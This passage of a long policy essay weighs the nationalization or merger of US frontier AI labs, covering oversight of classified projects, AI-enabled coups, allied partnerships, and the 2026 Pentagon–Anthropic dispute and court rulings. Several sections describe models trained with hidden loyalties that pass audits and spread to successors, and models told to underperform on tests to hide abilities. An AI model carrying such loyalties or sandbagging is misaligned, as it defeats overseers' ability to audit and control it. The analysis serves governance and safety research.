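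OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired METR, an independent nonprofit, to evaluate their models. A classified project could also end such outside testing, and its leaders could hide an embarrassing result by classifying it.

But outsiders' access to private labs has not been secure either. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 made companies tell the government when they planned very large training runs and share the results of their safety tests. It never required them to run particular tests, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Much outside testing therefore depended on the companies' goodwill. A federal project would come under officials who can demand documents by law, which METR cannot do. These officials would have stronger rights than today's outside observers, but there would be fewer of them, and they would all work under the same secrecy rules as the project.

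Chessen and Martell are more worried about public trust. They blame the slow spread of nuclear power partly on its association with nuclear weapons, although by their count nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years. High construction costs also hurt the industry, so the example is weak evidence about what secrecy alone would do. But it suggests that people may distrust a civilian technology because of its military origins, even if its safety record is good.

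### Two versions of an Apollo program

Several critics preferred the Apollo program as a model, but they wanted different things. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark and others, wants a large government program that would not build AGI. He would limit AI to tools that people can control. In practice, this means avoiding systems that are at once highly autonomous, able to do almost anything, and as capable as the best people.

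Aguirre's program could have four parts:

- security features built into AI chips, with the infrastructure to track and limit large-scale computing
- mathematical methods for proving that an AI system has a particular property, such as a working off switch
- a national effort to rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure
- public investment in using AI for science, through the Energy Department and the agencies that fund research and medicine

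The government could mostly run these projects in public. The third would also help protect model weights, since hackers often get in through flaws in ordinary software.

Under Aguirre's plan, the labs would remain private, and the state would not classify their work or give them a military mission. But it would decide what they may build. It would cap the computing that anyone may use to train a model, initially at 10^27 arithmetic operations, which was more than any developer had used by March 2025. It would also cap how fast models may run and require licenses for the most capable ones. Chinese developers would not have to obey American limits, so the plan needs international agreements in the longer run. Aguirre expects a Manhattan Project would make those agreements harder to reach.

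Chessen and Martell, in contrast, want the country to build AGI and lead the world in using it. Their program would pay for education, power plants, data, safety and security work, and research into approaches that companies neglect. It would avoid the secrecy of a Manhattan Project, but Tegmark's objection would still apply, because a civilian agency can also lose control of a machine that nobody understands. Outsiders would have a better chance of spotting the danger in an open program, but Chinese developers might also have more to copy.

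### Oversight inside classified programs

Any project that built frontier models in secret would need safeguards to replace the scrutiny of the outsiders it excluded. Hastings-Woodhouse collected precedents for such safeguards from nuclear safety, intelligence and defense contracting. Her evidence is better on how officials designed them than on how well they worked.

The clearest success is CRITIC, a warning system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could carry news of a dangerous model past several layers of management, but it would not help if the president already knew and wanted to continue.

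Inspectors general have more independence. A 1978 law lets them read an agency's records, issue subpoenas and investigate complaints from whistleblowers. The defense secretary must send Congress the Pentagon inspector general's findings twice a year, and the public gets an unclassified version within 60 days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, can also examine partnerships with companies, as it did with the Covid vaccine program in 2021. But that program was far more public than a secret AI project would be, so it is weak evidence of how well auditors could examine one. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that either office has the technical skill to judge AI safety. An ordinary inspector could discover that a team had skipped a required test, but might not know whether the test was any good. She suggests a special inspector general with expert staff,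 like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

Outside experts with clearances could supply that skill, but earlier panels often lacked power. In 1945 the Interim Committee, a civilian-led body, advised on the use of the atomic bomb. A panel of four physicists advised the committee, but they were not members and their recommendations were not binding. Officials had set up the panel partly to appease scientists who feared an arms race. Other scientists on the project opposed the panel's view in a report and a petition, but the United States still bombed Japan.

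Congress later gave the nuclear weapons complex a stronger watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must let the board into its facilities and answer its recommendations, but the department can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have binding authority, which would give it much more power than the nuclear board has.

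Finding members for the board would be difficult because many specialists work at the labs and would probably end up inside the project that the board was supposed to check. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. Reviewers would also depend on their clearances, and Oppenheimer lost his after advising against the hydrogen bomb. If the project's managers could withdraw reviewers' clearances, the board's legal powers would have little effect.

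Protected reporting lets staff raise dangers that their managers ignore. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's procedure, in which a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the technical disagreement. A representative can argue the case so that the employee stays anonymous, and the employee can appeal. She would use the procedure to settle disputes, whereas some agencies' dissent channels only pass complaints upward. Fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using such channels, and managers have occasionally retaliated even where the rules forbid it.

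Whistleblower law also has gaps. Since 2013 it has protected employees of government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who thinks a model has a one-in-twenty chance of escaping control might not be able to show that the danger is specific. One proposal would protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely. The federal office that handles whistleblower cases has also said it is "untested" whether the law covers people who use internal dissent channels. Congress could fix both problems, but these protections would cover only warnings to cleared officials. An engineer could still go to prison for telling a newspaper what the model had done, even if all those officials had ignored the warning.

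## 2025: who would command a centralized project

Warning a cleared official would be useless if that official were the one misusing the model. People on both sides of the dispute over state control fear that someone could use superintelligence to seize power. Aschenbrenner sees the main danger in private companies and thinks the state has the institutions to contain it. His critics think that AI would weaken those institutions and that putting every frontier lab under one command would make a seizure of power easier.

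### A chief executive or a president

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence to Elon Musk with final command of the American nuclear arsenal. Because democracies long ago decided that elected governments should command the military, he considers it more radical to leave such a weapon with a company and hope its chief executive becomes a benevolent dictator than to put it under state control.

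His case for the state is conservative. The American armed forces could seize power, but the Constitution, the courts and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have restrained them for more than two centuries. Nobody tries to restrain the government by giving companies their own nuclear weapons. He writes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He probably means OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days.

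Harris and Harris heard similar doubts. A former OpenAI researcher told them that "the function of the Board is to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. Another researcher thought the head of one leading lab would probably trade American security for a better chance of controlling superintelligence, and most of the others they asked about him broadly agreed. Harris and Harris don't name him or his lab, so outsiders can't check the accusation.

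Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that the state's tested institutions depend on people's cooperation, which AI could make unnecessary. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them may refuse. In October 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy left office rather than obey President Nixon's order to fire the prosecutor investigating him. The next official in line did fire the prosecutor, but the refusals alarmed Congress and the public, and Nixon resigned ten months later. An AI system trained to obey the president would have carried out the order without objection.

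A coup may need very few people. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Established democracies rarely have coups, partly because their soldiers are loyal to the system and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A person who commanded an army of robots would not have to recruit the first group of soldiers or worry about what the others would do.

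Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, which is far beyond anything that existed in April 2025. They also expect there to be many such systems. By 2030 the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10^23 calculations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second, so a company whose AI was as efficient as a brain could run between one million and ten billion copies. Even a million would far outnumber the few hundred researchers whom Aschenbrenner expects to staff The Project.

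Aschenbrenner is right that state institutions have a much better record than lab boards. But his list of checks includes generals who refuse illegal orders, and that check disappears if the generals' forces take orders directly from someone else. His argument is strongest if a lab builds superintelligence while people still run the army and the civil service, because the state could then restrain the company, and weaker if the state owns the superintelligence and uses it to replace those people.

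Davidson and colleagues do not trust chief executives either. In one of their invented scenarios, a company replaces its own staff with AI and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and takes over the country. They object to any small group having sole command, whether in a company or in the White House.

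### AI that obeys one person

The most direct route to a coup requires no deception. Suppose tension with a rival pushes the military to quickly replace soldiers with AI-run robots. Officials have to decide whose orders the robots will follow, and the president, as commander-in-chief, can reasonably demand obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. Even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought the robots, the president may later give an illegal order that they carry out.

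Careful developers would also find it hard to specify how a robot should behave. In a constitutional crisis, the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal. A robot may know less than a soldier would, and a commander with the best AI advisers could search for legal arguments that the robot would accept. Militaries have their own reasons not to want machines that second-guess orders, and today they leave legal judgments to human operators.

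Competing labs write different rules for their models, and an army can buy from more than one of them. If the labs merged, a single project might supply every AI system in the army and the civil service, all trained on the same rules about whom to obey. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, but a classified project would keep its rules secret, and only cleared staff might know that someone had put the president's orders above the law. Davidson and colleagues would give the project's full rules to several branches of government and publish a redacted version.

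### Hidden loyalties

A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its owner while working for somebody else, like a human spy. Davidson and colleagues describe how such a loyalty could spread from a lab into the army:

1. The head of a lab replaces most of its researchers with AI systems that obey him.
2. He orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and few people are left who could notice.
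3. That model helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on.
4. The government tests a later model, finds nothing wrong and installs it in weapons, which behave normally until he tells them to act.

In 2025 Davidson and colleagues thought that doing this to a prominent model without being noticed would be very hard, because the training would take too much technical work. Automated research would remove that obstacle. They think a lab's own executives are the most likely culprits, though an official or a foreign spy could also do it.

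*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) later tested whether auditors could catch a simple version, using models of three sizes built to have hidden loyalties. Auditors who could only question the models seldom found the loyalty, although they did better once they knew whom it favored. Checks of the training data reliably found the examples that had planted it. These loyalties were narrow, and a workforce of AI researchers trying to hide a broad one might leave fewer traces. Still, the result suggests that auditors need to see how a lab trained a model as well as how the model behaves.

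Merging the labs would remove the outsiders best able to audit for hidden loyalties. No other organization would know as much as the merged project about creating or detecting them, and the AI systems the project used for its own audits might share the loyalty they were meant to detect. With several labs, the army could use one company's models to monitor another's.

Classification would keep outside auditors away from the training data, where evidence of tampering is clearest, but many measures against theft also make tampering harder. If several people must approve every change to the weights, and the project keeps a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, a spy will struggle to alter a model unnoticed. So will an executive, but only if the rules apply to him. RAND designed its security levels to stop outside attackers and the employees they recruit, whereas Davidson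 and colleagues want security that also holds against the organization's most senior people.

### Exclusive access

Even if the army never replaces its soldiers, a small group could gain a great advantage if it alone had access to AI with superhuman skill at hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow, because rising costs may reduce the number of leading labs and the first lab to automate its research may leave the others behind. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months of full automation would bring as much progress from better software as three years did before automation. A rival four months behind would then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

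Access may also narrow inside the leading lab. Managers have good safety reasons to keep a model that can design weapons away from most employees. The chief executive could claim an exemption, and employees would find it hard to refuse. Once AI does the research, the lab no longer needs to give many researchers access to its best models. The few people who still have access could order a model to do badly on tests to hide its abilities from everyone else.

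A merged project would have no competitors and therefore little commercial reason to release its best work. Secrecy law would also give its leaders an excuse to keep others out. A president could cite national security both to demand full access and to deny it to Congress. In another of the invented scenarios, a president and a few officials keep the best hacking tools to themselves. When the legislature opposes him, the president uses the tools to take over part of the army's robots and disable the rest, then imposes martial law.

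Davidson and colleagues want many people to be able to use the model, which is in some tension with RAND's advice that as few people as possible be able to copy the weights. A lab could satisfy both by letting auditors, employees and members of Congress send requests through a monitored system that never gives them the weights. But many of those users would learn what the model can do, and officials who wanted to classify its abilities would object.

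### Forethought's case against a single Western project

Two of the coup report's three writers, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, had already examined whether to merge the labs. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note that Forethought published, as it did the report, concludes that nobody should be confident that merging would be good. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The two works share most of their reasoning, so they are not independent evidence.

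According to the note, a president has limited time and could be close to only some of five labs, leaving the others as separate centers of power. A single project and the White House would probably become closely intertwined. Competing labs also have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they sell powerful AI to the public to stay in business. The designers of a merged project could write similar checks into its rules, but its leaders could later drop them, whereas a company cannot choose to stop having competitors.

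Forethought accepts the usual argument that a single project would be easier to guard. But the project would also be a more valuable target, so it might face stronger attacks earlier, before its defenses were ready. A very large project could even have more people and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. Forethought concludes that merging the labs would probably make theft harder, but that China might also try harder. Criminals and weaker states could not increase their efforts so easily, so a merger might do more to keep weights away from them than from China, the thief that most worries the hawks.

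Davidson and Hadshar list several ways they could be wrong. They see no reason in principle why the government could not secure several labs, but admit they are not security experts. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is closer to 50% might accept a greater risk of tyranny in return for a project that could stop when its models looked dangerous, provided its leaders would stop.

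They think the design matters more than the number of projects. A well-run single project could be better than several badly regulated labs. In one design, the central project would handle only the main stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another design would keep the labs separate but require each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

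### Gladstone AI and the nuclear chain of command

Harris and Harris also devote a chapter to who would command a national project. They warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might have more power than any leader in history. If a model could do the work of thousands of people, one person at a computer might launch a crippling cyberattack without anyone else approving it or knowing about it. They still consider superintelligence under Xi Jinping the greatest danger to freedom, because an American project could at least have public oversight. This is a good reason to want an American lead, but several American labs could also provide that lead.

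Harris and Harris suggest learning from the command of nuclear weapons, which also has to combine speed, secrecy and democratic control. Specialists told them that in some circumstances base commanders or similar officers, rather than the president, can initiate a launch, subject to further checks. An AI project could also decide in advance which choices staff may make on the spot. A cyber operator might be free to block an attack at once, while starting a much larger training run would need several signatures and an elected official's approval. They leave open how many signatures a major decision should need, and how to find out whether someone in the chain of command is under threat or foreign influence.

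They also describe two limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons. Operators of nuclear weapons have few choices, mainly where to aim and whether to launch. The user of a general-purpose model can ask it for almost anything, so the project would need a way to check each instruction. Nuclear weapons also give their owner power mainly through the threat of destruction, whereas superintelligence might let its owner reshape society directly.

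The comparison has another weakness. Launch codes are meant to confirm that an order comes from someone entitled to give it, so they can stop an impostor or a rogue officer but not a president who abuses the office. Preventing a coup by the president would require checks that the nuclear system does not have.

Some of the chapter's other proposals come closer to this. Overseers would talk to the project's researchers directly and constantly, because dozens of officials and lab employees complained that policy teams filter what the government hears. Researchers would be required to report problems and legally protected when they did. Nobody would use a model alone if tests showed it was dangerously persuasive. The project could halt development if its oversight seemed likely to fail. Harris and Harris admit that all these checks take time to build and slow the work, and that leaders would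 still have to keep major decisions within a small group to prevent leaks.

If one department had to own the project, they would probably choose the Department of Energy, which has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the specialists they asked, including some government officials, thought the government would be bad at running frontier AI day-to-day. The government would therefore supervise a partnership with the labs and closely monitor security, control of the models and the integrity of the chain of command.

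Their funding plan works against this oversight. They want Congress to provide money that does not expire at the end of the year, so that a budget fight cannot freeze the project. They concede that this means Congress gives up some of its power. The annual funding vote is one of the few checks lawmakers could use even if the project hid almost everything else from them.

### Belfield's allied partnership

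In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes that the United States build frontier AI with democratic allies and private companies. He compares this partnership with private labs and a purely national project on seven criteria, and ranks it first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. A national project ranks above it on security but last on resisting misuse. The partnership ranks last on feasibility because so many governments would have to agree. These rankings are Belfield's judgments, which he presents as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

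Under Belfield's plan, the United States would make the final decisions, host the computers and run the security. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, have a right to raise concerns, and be able to leave. They would have some bargaining power because the United States depends on a Dutch company, ASML, for machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips. The plan's main precedent is the F-35 fighter, a program notorious for running late and over budget. The United States developed it with allies whose access depended on how much they paid.

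The partnership would begin with a pilot that bought the next generation of chips and trained one frontier model. If that went well, governments would increase their investment and eventually bring in the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by letting only the partnership buy the best chips. Belfield expects public debate in several countries over such an expensive program, and thinks a president would find it hard to secretly plan a surprise attack when allies knew about each training run.

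The right to leave would be most useful before the allies delivered the chips. Afterward, the United States would hold the computers and the weights, and an ally that left would take little with it. Britain was in that position when the Atomic Energy Act cut it off in 1946. Allied officials inside the project could still notice a plot and raise the alarm, but they would have no vote to stop it. The final stage would also bring back the danger of a single project with no independent competitor.

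Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) discusses joint development of AGI by governments, and *An international project to develop AGI*, also from Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought described both as closer to work in progress than its usual publications and did not plan to continue the research.

### Theft against abuse of power: an invented example

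The numbers in this example are invented to show how the case for merging depends on the risks someone assumes.

Suppose five labs each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five avoid theft is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one theft is 41%. If the government helps each lab cut its risk to 4%, the chance of at least one theft falls to 18.5%. A single merged project with equally good security would have a 4% chance.

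Suppose also that an abuse of power is five times as bad as a theft. Replacing five insecure labs with one project lowers the risk of theft by 37 percentage points, which would offset a 7.4-point increase in the risk of abuse.

| Alternative to the merged project | Chance of at least one theft | Merging is better only if it adds less abuse risk than |
|---|---|---|
| Five labs at 10% each | 41% | About 7.4 points |
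| Five labs at 4% each | 18.5% | About 2.9 points |

A merger should therefore be compared with labs that have received state help, and its benefit is then much smaller. In this example, securing the labs without merging them provides about 60% of the reduction in theft.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Thefts would probably not be independent, since labs buy many of the same chips and hire each other's staff. In the extreme case, where any method that works against one lab works against all five, the chance of theft from five secured labs is only 4%, and merging them would not reduce it. A merged project might also attract stronger attacks, as Forethought fears. If these raised its risk of theft from 4% to 10%, then even with independent thefts it would be better than five secured labs only if it added less than about 1.7 percentage points of abuse risk.

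The assumption that abuse is five times as bad as theft is just as uncertain. A stolen model may be out of date within a year, while a dictatorship backed by superintelligence could last indefinitely. If abuse were twenty times as bad, the limits in the table would fall to about 1.8 and 0.7 points. But if a dictatorship stole the model and could use it to dominate other countries, theft might be nearly as bad as abuse at home, and merging would look much better.

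The example also leaves out war, loss of control, and abuse by the labs themselves. If Aschenbrenner is right about chief executives, merging could lower the total risk of abuse, and there would be no added risk to weigh against theft. There is no record of AI-enabled coups to use in estimating the most important number, so people's answers will mostly reflect whom they trust.

### Safeguards and what they cost

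Davidson and colleagues would avoid a single project unless other risks made it necessary, and would build protections against a coup into any such project from the start. Many of their safeguards would slow the project. They would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty. But researchers who study hidden loyalties also have to create them, and a model cannot easily distinguish the two purposes. The project could allow the work and later check the records against each person's duties, or require several people to approve it first, but either option would slow safety researchers down.

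Separate teams could write a model's rules, prepare its data and train it, with several people reviewing all the code. This would make it hard for one person to tamper with the whole process. The arrangement would become more burdensome as AI improved, because people would be checking work that AI could otherwise finish by itself.

For military AI, the simplest safeguard is to make sure nobody commands enough of it to stage a coup. Many human officers could each command a small group of machines, or several commanders could have to approve orders to a large group, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. This might slow the response to an attack. Davidson and colleagues also suggest an off switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment, though an enemy who learned how to trigger it could disarm the country. They are less sure about banning autonomous weapons from firing at citizens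 at home. The ban would barely slow military operations abroad, and it would leave human soldiers, who can refuse orders, to deal with any domestic uprising.

Other safeguards would require showing secret material to more people. Auditors looking for hidden loyalties would need the training data, the code and the record of changes to it. Members of Congress from every major party would need to know what the models could do and who was using them. Each additional person could leak, and a foreign spy would have more people to approach. To limit this risk, auditors could question an AI system that has read the secret material but cannot reveal it. They would then have to trust that system, which might itself have a hidden loyalty.

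How widely a project should share an AI ability would depend on the ability. Davidson and colleagues would limit weapons design to several government bodies and give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. They would release strategic and political advice to the public where possible, so that no leader had a monopoly on it. China would get that advice too, and China hawks might think this drawback outweighs the benefit.

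Buying military AI from several independent projects would protect strongly against hidden loyalties, but it is incompatible with a full merger. Letting several companies adapt and sell a central project's models would preserve some competition, but it would not protect against a hidden loyalty already in the original model. It could also put copies of the weights in more places that need guarding.

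Contracts could also limit what the government does with a company's models. Neither side could change the terms alone, so officials might have to negotiate during a crisis. They also may not accept that a company can refuse them, as the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic showed.

A determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if it were easy, so even removable obstacles would prevent some attempts. They also think politicians and executives have a reason to agree on limits now, while none of them knows who will be in command. As with safety checkpoints, Congress would have to settle the rules on audits, appointments and access before it paid for the first training run, which would delay the start of a centralized project.

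## 2025 to spring 2026: partial measures and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2025 the government left the labs separate, so Congress had no combined project to write rules for. The government bought the labs' models, offered them help with security and invited them to work with its scientists. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Officials threatened to force it to supply its model, then tried to cut it off from every company that does business with the military.

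### Soft nationalization

Some AI governance researchers predicted in 2024 that the state would take control of the labs gradually, which they called soft nationalization. As models became more important to national security, officials would use one power after another to influence what labs built and whom they served, turning to outright ownership only as a last resort. The researchers thought a merged project like Aschenbrenner's was unlikely, partly because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built AI into the rest of their businesses. Officials also tended to credit private competition for the American lead.

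On this view, control consists of separate policy levers, which officials can combine as they need them. The main ones rest on different laws:

| Lever | Legal basis | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Federal procurement law | Buy models and insist on terms of use |
| Clearances | Executive orders on industrial security | Vet the people and sites that handle secrets |
| Compulsory reports | Defense Production Act | Demand information about training runs and safety tests |
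| Priority orders | Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first |
| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Bar foreign users and customers |
| Exclusion of suppliers | Two laws on supply chain risk | Remove a company's products from military systems |
| Shareholding | Agreement with the company and authority to spend | Gain a financial interest, sometimes with votes |
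| Licenses to train or release models | A new act of Congress | Stop a company from building or selling a model at home |

Most of these powers are older than frontier AI. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and President Biden used it in 2023 to order companies to report large training runs.

The forecast has fitted events better than Aschenbrenner's, but it is easier to satisfy. Almost any contract, rule or export control counts as a step toward soft nationalization, and only a merger of the labs or a complete retreat by the government would clearly refute it. The term covers both a contract to use a model and a power to block its release, though only the second gives the state control of a lab.

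### Los Alamos, the AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

By August 2025, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos was using a commercial frontier model for secret research. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its supercomputer Venado had moved to a classified network and was running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) describes the deal made that January, under which OpenAI and Microsoft would install the model and scientists at Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the country's other nuclear weapons laboratories, would share it. Los Alamos also said the national laboratories were already using OpenAI models for hundreds of purposes, including energy research.

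The arrangement gave the government use of a model but no say over what OpenAI trained next. Running o3 on Venado meant putting a copy of the model's weights there. The classified network protects that copy and the scientists' questions, but not copies elsewhere. In a dispute, OpenAI can close an online customer's account, but a laboratory with the weights on its own machine could keep running them, even if its contract required it to stop.

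In the AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House dealt with theft more directly. It directed the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI center and the intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their work against hackers and disloyal employees. It also called for technical standards for high-security data centers that the military and intelligence agencies would use. These standards were voluntary for private labs, but they could still spread if companies that build data centers for both government and private customers adopted one secure design. A separate measure would give the Pentagon priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency. That is a limited form of control, because a lab could lose the machines it was renting during a training run.

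Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further in September 2025, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would bar a company from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless the company joined an Energy Department testing program. The department could demand the code, training data and weights, and a company that disobeyed would pay at least $1 million a day.

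The bill would require the Energy Department to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including potential nationalization. The mention of nationalization has led people to expect more from the bill than it contains, since nothing in it would transfer a lab to the state. As introduced, it made participation in testing a condition of release but did not require a model to pass. The state would gain some control over release and a great deal of information. The weights might become less secure, because the department could hold copies of every leading company's model and would become a target for spies.

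The executive order that launched President Trump's Genesis Mission in November 2025 compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But the mission's purpose was to speed up scientific research by connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and data with AI models and automated laboratories. Twenty-four organizations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in December to take part. The order told the Energy Department to set security rules for its partners, which may protect models and data inside the shared system. The government got more use of the AI labs' models, while the AI labs kept their other customers and decided for themselves what to train.

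None of this tested what would happen if a lab said no.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic was a well-established military supplier when its dispute with the Pentagon began. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of AI in weapons that kill without human control.

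In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put a similar clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have undercut a rule meant for all suppliers.

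Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained each prohibition in emails to the Pentagon. He thought AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough. He also thought Claude might collect more information about them than its user intended. He thought Claude could not yet operate weapons reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Amodei wrote that these limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models and that the company was not second-guessing how the military conducted operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

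The Pentagon's main argument was about who should make decisions about military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them, and the president said those decisions belonged to the commander-in-chief. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the military could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

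Michael also feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from working, citing an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that, according to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Neither side disputes that, before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it he had no objection to the use.

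Both sides had a democratic argument. In the Pentagon's favor, voters can remove a president who misuses the army but have no such power over Amodei. In Anthropic's favor, Congress had not decided how far officials could use AI to watch Americans, yet the Pentagon wanted a supplier to accept any use that existing law allowed. Davidson and colleagues had proposed contracts as one safeguard against the misuse of military AI. Anthropic's contract was an example, but its weakness was that the government could threaten the company with the powers of the state.

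### Compulsion and exclusion

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the armed forces could not do without Claude, even though the first implied that it endangered them.

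It is uncertain whether the Defense Production Act would have worked. Its priority power lets the government make a company accept an order and fill it ahead of others, which suits a shortage of steel or batteries better than a dispute over permitted uses. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its prohibitions were terms of sale and that a Claude trained to behave differently was a new product. The government could have replied that officials may override those exceptions and that it wanted only the model the military was already using. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide the question.

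Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to switch. He warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the change. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defense.

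On March 2 Michael completed a four-page memo on the risk, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the formal designation. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close". More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

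### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a separate court (Anthropic, 2026). Section 3252 of the military code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines risk more broadly and sends challenges to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

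Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage and that a company did not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also not properly considered milder measures, and had taken its risk assessment from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, instead of from the intelligence official its rules required. Government lawyers conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

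Lin also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She cited the insults in the president's and Hegseth's posts, how quickly the paperwork followed, and Michael's friendly email. She found that officials had violated the Fifth Amendment as well, by giving the company no chance to respond before they acted. She rejected one of Anthropic's broader claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown that he clearly lacked the authority. The Pentagon could still use ordinary procurement processes to stop buying Claude.

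The D.C. Circuit was more deferential to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

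Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product in a way that denies the military its use, whatever the motive. According to Bot Mutiny, he wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority found that officials had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, so its free-speech claim failed. It also thought that the lack of advance notice did not harm Anthropic, because the company later sent a response, which Hegseth rejected.

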